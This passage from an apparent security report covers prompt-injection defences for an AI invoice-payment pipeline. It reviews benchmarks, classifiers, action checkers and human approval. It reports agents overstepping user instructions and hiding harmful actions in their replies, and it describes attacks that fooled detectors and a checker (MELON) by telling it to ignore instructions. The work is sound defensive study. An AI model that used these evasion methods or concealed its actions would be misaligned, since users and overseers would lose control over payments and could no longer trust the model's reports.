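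Their solution gives the agent and Progent different inputs. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. Progent receives only these messages, after a check that none is missing, repeated or out of order. If the check fails, the policy permits nothing, so an attacker may be able to halt the work but can't choose the permissions.

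| 40 attacked sessions | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 2 | 27 |
| Compaction, policy from the summary | 7 | 9 |
| Compaction, policy from tagged messages, summary shown as a tool result | 0 | 19 |

The check takes less than half a millisecond. Most of the remaining lost utility seems to come from using a summary, because an agent that read the user's original messages instead completed 26 tasks under the same protection. The protection does not work when the user defers to a document. If the user says "pay whatever the notice asks", the notice again determines the account.

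OpenAI changed Codex's reviewer in October 2026 so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Fei and colleagues built a similar filter and found that it worked as well as their own within one process, but it accepted forged messages that came back through a file the agent could edit.

The redrawn invoice pipeline avoids the problem because it starts a new context for each invoice and its payment rule never depends on a conversation.

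### Five controls and their gaps

Dash and colleagues propose narrowing write rules, isolating sources and recording where content came from, but they didn't test any of these controls. The drawbacks and gaps below therefore come mostly from comparing each control with the attacks above.

The search should run with the rights of the person asking, checked at the time of the query. A retrieval agent often has its own account that can read everything, so anyone who can question the agent can borrow its access. If the clerk's identity arrives in a delegated token, the search program can remove every passage she isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest. Removing them afterwards could leave the model with nothing, because forbidden passages might have taken all five places. This control requires a permission lookup for every search and a link from every passage to its document's current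 permissions. It protects confidential text but does little against false text. The email used to steal the SSH keys would pass the check because it was in the user's own mail.

Each passage also needs a label showing where it came from. The program that splits the documents should attach the label, because a passage from page 12 no longer includes the letterhead on page 1 that identified its source. A note written by an agent inherits the labels of everything the agent had read, under the rule for combining labels given earlier. Old documents of unknown origin must be treated as untrusted, which may at first mean most of the store. Labels added later are unreliable, since Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Louck that once an agent has summarised an untrusted claim, or planted sources have appeared to confirm it, no check of content or lineage can reliably recover its status. Even a correct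 label doesn't stop a model from treating the passage as true, so a program has to act on the label. An attacker who has broken into a trusted author's account bypasses this control completely.

Separate stores for different trust levels are easier to enforce than labels, because a program that makes payments can be given no connection to the untrusted store. However, somebody has to sort the documents, and questions that need both stores take two searches. Separation can also help an attacker who plants text in the untrusted store. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that planted text ranks higher when fewer good passages compete with it, and separation removes the company's own documents from that store. The main way past this control is to trick whoever moves documents into the trusted store.

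Memory writes should go through code that accepts only specified fields, such as a date or a choice from a list. This code discards anything its designers didn't anticipate, including useful lessons, and still accepts false values in permitted fields. Where free-text notes are unavoidable, a cautious policy on what to save is not enough, as OpenClaw stored 68% of the commands that waited for the user's agreement. The invoice pipeline needs no notes because the payment system already records what the company paid.

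Expiry dates limit how long undetected poison can act, but good information also expires and must be reconfirmed or lost. Yang and colleagues found that the influence of poison faded over later sessions in four of the five memory systems, but poison continued to affect about 15% of tasks in the fifth, which keeps some memories permanently in the context. Expiry also doesn't stop an attack that takes effect before the expiry date, such as the next morning. If an agent acts on poison and saves a record of what it did, that record can carry the poison past its original expiry date, so a new note should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

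Deletion has the same difficulty. With the tuned poison, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one such descendant, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place. The store therefore has to record which entries each note came from. This takes extra space and has to start before an attack.

### The contract store and the vendor records

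The two stores need different settings because the pipeline searches the contracts by meaning but looks up a vendor record by its exact supplier number, which leaves no ranking for an attacker to manipulate.

| Control | Contract store | Vendor records |
|---|---|---|
| Rights at query time | The clerk's rights, limited further to the supplier that sent the invoice | The payment program can read the account field but not the notes |
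| Origin labels | Who drafted and who signed each document, copied to every passage | Who entered each field, and who confirmed it by phone |
| Separate stores | Signed contracts apart from drafts, letters and proposed amendments | Confirmed accounts apart from what suppliers typed into the registration form |
| Restricted writes | Only the legal department can add a signed contract | Only staff can change an account, after calling a number already on file |
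| Expiry and deletion | Ended contracts leave the search index, along with any notes made from them | An account unused for a year needs a new confirmation |

The search must be limited to one supplier because the clerk is allowed to read every contract, so her access rights alone wouldn't keep a rival's planted text out of a search about Acme. The limit also leaves a planted Acme document with almost no competition in the ranking, so it will almost certainly reach the model. The damage is small because the retrieval agent can only choose from Acme's own contracts.

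The false amendment about the 120-euro rate would stay among the unsigned letters, where the payment program can't use it. If someone in the legal department signs it by mistake, the pipeline will treat it as a genuine contract. A person in finance should therefore enter the spending limit separately, rather than have a model extract it from the contract.

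## Checking each action while the pipeline runs

Even if the company guards its stores carefully, some hostile text will reach a model, because the invoice pipeline opens mail from strangers every day. Continuous verification runs a series of checks just before each tool call, giving the company a last chance to stop a call that hostile text has caused. Ordinary code can make some of these checks by exact comparison. Others depend on the judgement of a model or a person, and researchers have begun to measure how often each makes mistakes.

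### Five checks on one payment

Suppose the payments agent in the original pipeline asks to pay 4,200 euros to the account in the poisoned PDF. The enforcement point holds the call until it has answers to five questions:

1. **Is the credential current?** The token must be unexpired, issued for this tool and presented with the right key, and the clerk must not have stopped the run.
2. **Does the call fit the policy?** Code compares the account with the vendor record and the amount with the contract and the budget.
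3. **Does the call fit the user's task?** The clerk asked the pipeline to pay invoices, so a payment fits and a request for all the contracts doesn't. This usually takes a model to judge.
4. **Does the content look like an attack?** A detector scans what the agent has read. The scan should run when the text arrives, before the agent reads it, and the enforcement point can look up the result later.
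5. **Must a person approve?** The company decides in advance which calls need this.

The false account fails the second check, so the call never reaches the less reliable checks that follow. Passing a later check should never reverse an earlier refusal. Otherwise, an attacker who could fool the model in step 3 would also get past the vendor record.

If the clerk takes 20 minutes to approve a payment, a one-minute payment token will have expired and other payments may have used up the budget. The agent should therefore get its token after the approval, and the code should repeat the first two checks. The call's arguments must stay fixed throughout, so that the payment that runs is the one she approved. If the detector or the checking model is down, the payment has to wait.

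In the redrawn pipeline, a program schedules the payments and can't depart from its task, so the third check is unnecessary. That check matters more for agents whose work varies between requests.

### Classifiers and probes

An injection classifier is a model that scores how closely a text resembles an attack. The operator picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as suspect. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate invoices. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four of these classifiers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For three of them, the developers had further trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks.

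A probe looks at the agent's own model instead of the text. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Developers record these for texts with and without injections and train a small function to tell the two apart. In its simplest form, with *h* as the activations, the probe is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

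`score = σ(w · h + b)`

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes *h*. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its models has to rely on whatever probes the vendor runs.

The operator also has to decide what happens after a detection. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code adds a warning to the agent's context before the agent sees the suspicious result. The work continues, but safety then depends on the model heeding the warning. The invoice pipeline could be stricter and set the invoice aside, since there is no legitimate reason for an invoice to contain white text on a white page.

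Both kinds of detector look for signs of an instruction, so they miss a false account number in the ordinary payment field of an invoice.

### Comparing the action with the task

A task-alignment check ignores how an instruction got in and compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. Auto mode, the Claude Code feature that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, works like this:

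1. Fixed rules let harmless calls through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For any other call, a model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and answers with a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it answers "block", the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. The agent gets the reason for a refusal and may try a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

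Anthropic withholds tool results from the checking model because hostile text enters through them. It also withholds the agent's own explanations because they can lead the checker to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already agreed. The checker therefore lacks some useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

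For the same reason, the checker would not catch the false account. It would see a clerk's request to pay this week's invoices and a call that pays one, but not where the account number came from. Even when the evidence is available, the checker often treats a vague request as consent. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorised the action.

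A sub-agent treats the planner as its user, so anything the planner requests looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It checks again when the sub-agent returns, because the sub-agent may have read something hostile while working. The first check can block the handover, but the second only attaches a warning. In a pipeline with several vendors, the company would have to run these checks itself and pass the clerk's original request along with every message.

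Two research systems detect injection by running a model on a task that the attacker doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If a tool call appears in both runs, it must have come from the tool results rather than the user's request. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead.

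### How the checkers themselves get fooled

A model that checks text for attacks has to read the text, which exposes it to the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested this on twelve published defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks. The team instead used adaptive attacks. In the automated versions, a program proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended system, and altered the best ones for another round. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

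| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
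| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that the model can still repeat a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against users who want harmful content, and the other ten guard mainly against injection. The tests differed too much to rank the defences.

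One attack text that got past the Protect AI detector was a note about a company policy that required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. It reads like a routine office note, so a classifier strict enough to flag it would also flag many legitimate ones. The attack on MELON targeted the checking run itself. It told any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions above. The second run obeyed and made no suspicious calls, so MELON cleared the first run.

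Using several detectors together didn't stop the attacks either. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results show that a determined attacker can beat such defences, but not how often one would do so in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the detectors received confidence scores after every attempt, whereas a fraudulent supplier learns only whether the money arrives. However, anyone can download an open detector and practise against it, so a builder who uses one should assume that serious attackers have done so. None of the twelve defences tracked labels or enforced fixed rules on tool calls, so the paper is not evidence against defences that do.

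### What filters still stop

Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, since detectors block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. The best figures for their value come from Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's tests on release. Professional attackers wrote injections for 129 web environments, and the company ran each ten times. With reasoning switched on and no safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 fell for 31.5% of the attempts. Anthropic reports that the rate was 0.5% with the model's browser safeguards on.

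The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), also from Anthropic, reports a repeat of the browser test with auto mode, which combines probes on incoming text with the check on outgoing actions. The table shows results from both cards, all with reasoning on. "Computer use" means the model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario was attempted ten times in the browser tests and 200 times in the others, and it counts as broken if any attempt succeeded.

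| Test | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, browser, auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Opus 5, coding, probes only | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

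The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% is close to the best case. In coding, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios against Opus 4.8 with safeguards. In computer use, the safeguards made no significant difference over 200 attempts. The apparent rise in attack success comes from one scenario out of 14, in which a single attempt succeeded. The benefit also depends on the model. The browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50.7% to 23.6%.

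Safeguards have improved quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported that the original safeguards for its browser extension had cut the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a new version cut it to 1.4%. The post warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is a generous reading of Opus 5's result, which was no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The article does say that this holds only with auto mode on. The result is also statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of scenarios, and the attackers had developed their texts against Opus 4.7, not the guarded Opus 5. Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than reality in other ways, because real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk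 detection with every attempt. That seems fair for a web page written to catch any passing agent, but less so for a supplier who can send invoices to the same company for months.

Anthropic also argues that the two layers of auto mode fail independently, since one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. If so, and each missed 10% of attacks, both would miss only 1%. But an attack that resembles ordinary business can get past both for the same reason. Both layers miss the false account number every time, for example, and only the vendor record stops it.

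Trajectory Labs ran an independent comparison in July 2026, although Anthropic commissioned it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had few successful attacks to prevent. The comparison was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the automatic reviewer in Codex cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

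Efficiency is another argument for filters. Wang and colleagues found that none of eight defences combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Text filters were the efficient ones, but they were weak against sophisticated attacks. Putting a filter in front of strict rules makes sense, as long as nobody loosens the rules because the filter is there.

### False alarms at 10,000 calls a day

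Attacks are rare compared with honest calls, so even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a larger company handles 2,000 invoices a day with five tool calls each, which makes 10,000 calls, and attackers have hijacked ten of them. Auto mode's full check blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff, and caught 83% of the real cases of overstepping. At those rates, the company would get:

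- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- real alarms: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8

About one alarm in six would be real. In general, if π is the share of calls that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of harmless calls that it blocks, then

`share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)`

Small changes in the set-up make a large difference. The last column assumes two minutes of a person's time per alarm.

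| Set-up | False alarms | Real alarms | Share real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check on every call | 40 | 8 | 17% | 1.6 hours |
| Fast yes-or-no stage only | 849 | 9 | 1% | 29 hours |
| Full check on payments only | 8 | 8 | 51% | 33 minutes |
| Full check on every call, one attack a day | 40 | 0.8 | 2% | 1.4 hours |

The fast stage blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and catches 93.4% of bad ones. Using it alone would require nearly four full-time reviewers to catch one more attack a day. Checking only the 2,000 payments removes four fifths of the false alarms without missing any more attacks, provided that all ten attacks target payments. The last row is probably closest to an ordinary day, and on most days there may well be no attacks.

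These rates come from coding, so a company would have to measure its own on a few thousand past invoices. The 83% is probably too high for injected text, because agents that overstep by accident don't disguise what they are doing.

A false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. A payment can't be made another way, so each of the 40 false alarms leaves a payment, or another step in handling a supplier's invoice, waiting for a person.

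### What people catch when they are asked to approve

Evidence from coding agents is discouraging about human approval, which sounds like the strongest of the five checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, which couldn't actually run, and recorded the tester's answer.

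Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The testers caught just six cases that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to auto mode's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic had a product to promote, so the 13.6% may be too low for people guarding their own systems. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss and matches what researchers have long found about security warnings. A clerk with 200 payments to confirm would show the same decline.

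People also switch off the approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and nearly half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules are so broad that they permit almost anything.

Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. Before the change, Anthropic had the safety group Apollo Research attack auto mode. After repairs, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Among real sessions that a safety filter had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

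Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", but the average reviewer is a low standard. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and payments to strangers should be treated the same way.

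In practice, a pipeline should ask a person to approve only the few actions that need a closer look. The invoice pipeline could pay routine invoices under its fixed rules and send the clerk only the exceptions, such as the first payment to a changed account, an amount above the purchase order, or an invoice that a detector flagged. If 2% of her 200 invoices are exceptions, she has four to review and time to phone the supplier about each.

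### PRUDENTIA: counting and reducing approvals

PRUDENTIA, the version of FIDES whose planner knows the security policies, is an attempt to reduce the number of requests without weakening the protection. Kolluri and colleagues (February 2026) judge a defence by how many requests it makes unnecessary, and define two measures for this. Let *v* be the number of calls in a task that break the policy and so need a person:

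`approval load = sum of v over all completed tasks`

`TCR@k = tasks completed with v ≤ k / all tasks`

TCR stands for task completion rate. If an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the others with 0, 2 and 5 approvals, its approval load is 7, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@2 is 50%. The two measures have to be read together because failed tasks add nothing to the load, so an agent that gives up on hard tasks can seem to need few approvals.

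On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action had an approval load of 48.2. Adding labels and policy checks, and asking only when a check failed, cut the load to 32.4 with the same share of tasks completed. The load was 18.8 with FIDES and about 17 with PRUDENTIA. The gap between these two was much wider with o4-mini, where FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and PRUDENTIA 19.2, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed one to four per task. But those tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers wrote.

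PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals a user must give in two ways. Before opening a variable, its planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to endorse the text in the variable. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent carries out all ten tasks without asking again.

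Endorsing a list of ten actions at once spares the user nine decisions, but it also approves any action an attacker has added to the list. Suppose the seventh action is to email the supplier list to an "auditor" at an outside address. If the user approved each action separately, she would see that call on its own, with the recipient shown. Once she endorses the whole list, she sees no further approval requests, and the trusted-action policy that should have stopped the email permits it.

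Ten separate approvals give her only one chance to catch the attacker, though, because only one of the requests is bad. It comes seventh, after she has got used to clicking "yes" on six harmless ones. She might do better with one careful look at the whole list. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of single requests. This only hints that reviewing the whole list is safer, since users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

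Kolluri and colleagues didn't test which works better. They took their measurements on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. For their security result, they assumed that she would stop every injected call. They left the design of the approval window to later work, but suggested that it show where the data came from and how far the system trusts it. The software can supply that information without a model, so an attacker can't alter it. They left out the equivalent shortcut for confidentiality, a blanket permission to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation.

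A builder can limit the damage from a bad endorsement. The window should show the exact text the model will receive, including any hidden text, and let the user endorse single items instead of the whole email. The endorsement should expire when the task ends. Most importantly, it should change only the label and leave the fixed rules in force. If a pipeline relied on labels alone and the clerk endorsed a poisoned invoice, the attacker's account number would become trusted data and a valid argument for `schedule_payment`. If the rule from the vendor record still applied, the payment would fail even if several people had approved the PDF.

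## Testing against attackers who know the defences

A company can find out whether its pipeline is safe only by attacking it, because safety depends on how the models, rules and people behave together when somebody tries to get past them. A rule that ties every payment to the vendor record, for example, looks safe when considered alone, but that doesn't establish that the whole pipeline is safe. Published scores can still help the company choose the parts if the builder knows what the scores measure.

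### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates four settings (banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace), each with its own data and tools. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and the injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, then runs the agent. Afterwards, a program inspects the environment, for example the list of transfers, and counts the attack as successful if the attacker's goal was met. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, used all 949 pairs in a recent version of AgentDojo.

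Inspecting the environment after an attack avoids disputes about what happened. In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. For one old model, the figures were 18.5% and 9.8%.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if it achieves the attacker's goal, even if the agent abandons the user's task. Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest on AgentDojo tasks in which contestants won only if the agent also completed the user's task, but the paper's headline figures count the attacker's goal alone. Requiring both comes closer to measuring undetected fraud, while counting only the attacker's goal comes closer to measuring total damage.

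AgentDojo's usual attack wraps the malicious instruction in text that calls it important. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, think many newer models have probably trained on such templates. A model can learn to refuse this wording but remain vulnerable to others, and a developer can adjust a defence until the known attacks fail. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such a score measures only resistance to known attacks, although people assume it covers attackers in general. The good scores of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly come from tests against known attacks.

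### AgentDyn and over-blocking

The choice of user tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Li and colleagues counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way. Costa and colleagues counted more, apparently by a looser definition. An agent asked to pay a bill can predict both of its calls, `read_file` and `send_money`, before it opens anything, so a defence that freezes the plan loses little. AgentDojo's data also rarely contains legitimate instructions from third parties, so a filter can treat every instruction in that data as an attack and rarely be wrong.

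AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, which combine with 28 injection tasks to make 560 test cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The attacker can write only where a stranger plausibly could, such as in an advertising banner.

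These are the results with GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
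| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the agents with low attack rates complete hardly any work. CaMeL's fixed program, for example, can't respond to a login page it wasn't written to handle. Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start but are needed later. PromptGuard2 discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, so anyone who can plant suspicious text can stop the work.

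The results are better evidence about lost work than about security. GPT-4o is old, and Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed the approvals that some defences rely on. CaMeL might do better with careful preparation, since *AutoDojo* (2026) describes it as needing extensive policies for each set of tasks.

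Frozen plans do no harm in the invoice pipeline, which makes the same calls every time. A filter that blocks legitimate instructions could still do harm, because real invoices are full of them ("pay within 30 days", "quote this number"). A filter like ProtectAI's might hold back most of the incoming mail.

### Attackers that improve

AutoDojo is a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of using a fixed list. It also sorts tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, 12 leave open which action to take, 30 leave open some detail of the action, and 18 specify everything. The clerk's request to "pay this week's invoices" leaves open some detail of the action, because the amounts have to come from the suppliers' own documents.

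*Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows how much training can improve an attacker. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts shape later ones, to train a language model to write injections. At the start of its training against GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 6.1% of cases. Further training raised this to 45.0% against the same, unchanged target.

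Against the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had never practised on, the same attacker succeeded in 2.9% of AgentDyn cases at the first attempt and 7.3% within ten. The researchers couldn't afford to train against Sol, so those figures probably understate what a dedicated attacker could do. The ten-attempt success rate also varied widely, from 16.7% in the GitHub cases to only 2.5% in those about daily life.

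### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest published test with human attackers is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI laboratories and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The arena followed a 2025 contest against 22 agents, whose models are now out of date.

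The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in coding and 8 in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take one harmful action related to its task. For example, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

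Attackers could see the conversation so far, the exact tool call they had to cause and the tools the agent had already used. They could also study the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations wouldn't affect which ones people attacked.

In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action. Then a language model scored the agent's reply to the user, which had to conceal both the injection and the action. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, considers the concealment requirement the contest's main novelty, since a user who reads only the reply has no reason to investigate.

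Attackers' success rates across 37 of the scenarios ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

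These rates understate the risk to a payment system, because a fraudulent payment costs the same whether or not the agent admits to it. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus hid the action only 24% of the times it carried it out, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. In the redrawn invoice pipeline, a program compiles the summary from payment records, so no model can hide anything.

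After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Only 44 of these had broken Opus 4.5, but they worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which tells the agent that it is in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's AI testing centre, concludes that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. The transfer results suggest that a company with models from several vendors could start by collecting test attacks on the strongest one.

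Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see so much of the conversation. That seems right about what attackers know, but it doesn't seem to account for how long they can keep trying. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the three-week contest, and a supplier has years. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off. Against Kimi K2, 35% of the rerun attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it, so switching it on might help a little.

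Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents inside the software that companies deploy. The bounty should be more useful to builders than tests of models on their own.

### What the laboratories report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Claude Opus 5 was released a month later. According to The Decoder, attackers in Gray Swan's test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

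| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63.0% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% | Not given |

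The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes the attacks as very strong. Narisetty and colleagues describe the same figures as results on coding tasks. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Safeguards reduced its computer-use figure from 78.6% to 57.1%. The Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), which compares it with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's result as the share of attacks resisted and adds that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

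The results in this table are not comparable enough to rank the models. Opus 4.5 was tested before the Arena, in which it was also a target, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% reflects a change of test as well as better models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have used attacks of very different strength. Newer models have their own results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the November system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which is worth reading for any company that wants to use that model.

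### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

`P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

With Opus 4.5's 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, more than the reported rates.

The gap probably arises because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Attackers soon break the easy ones, and breaking them again doesn't add to the total. Later attempts can raise the total only by breaking harder scenarios, where each attempt is less likely than average to succeed.

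A simple model with two groups of scenarios fits the figures well. Suppose attackers succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the other 37%:

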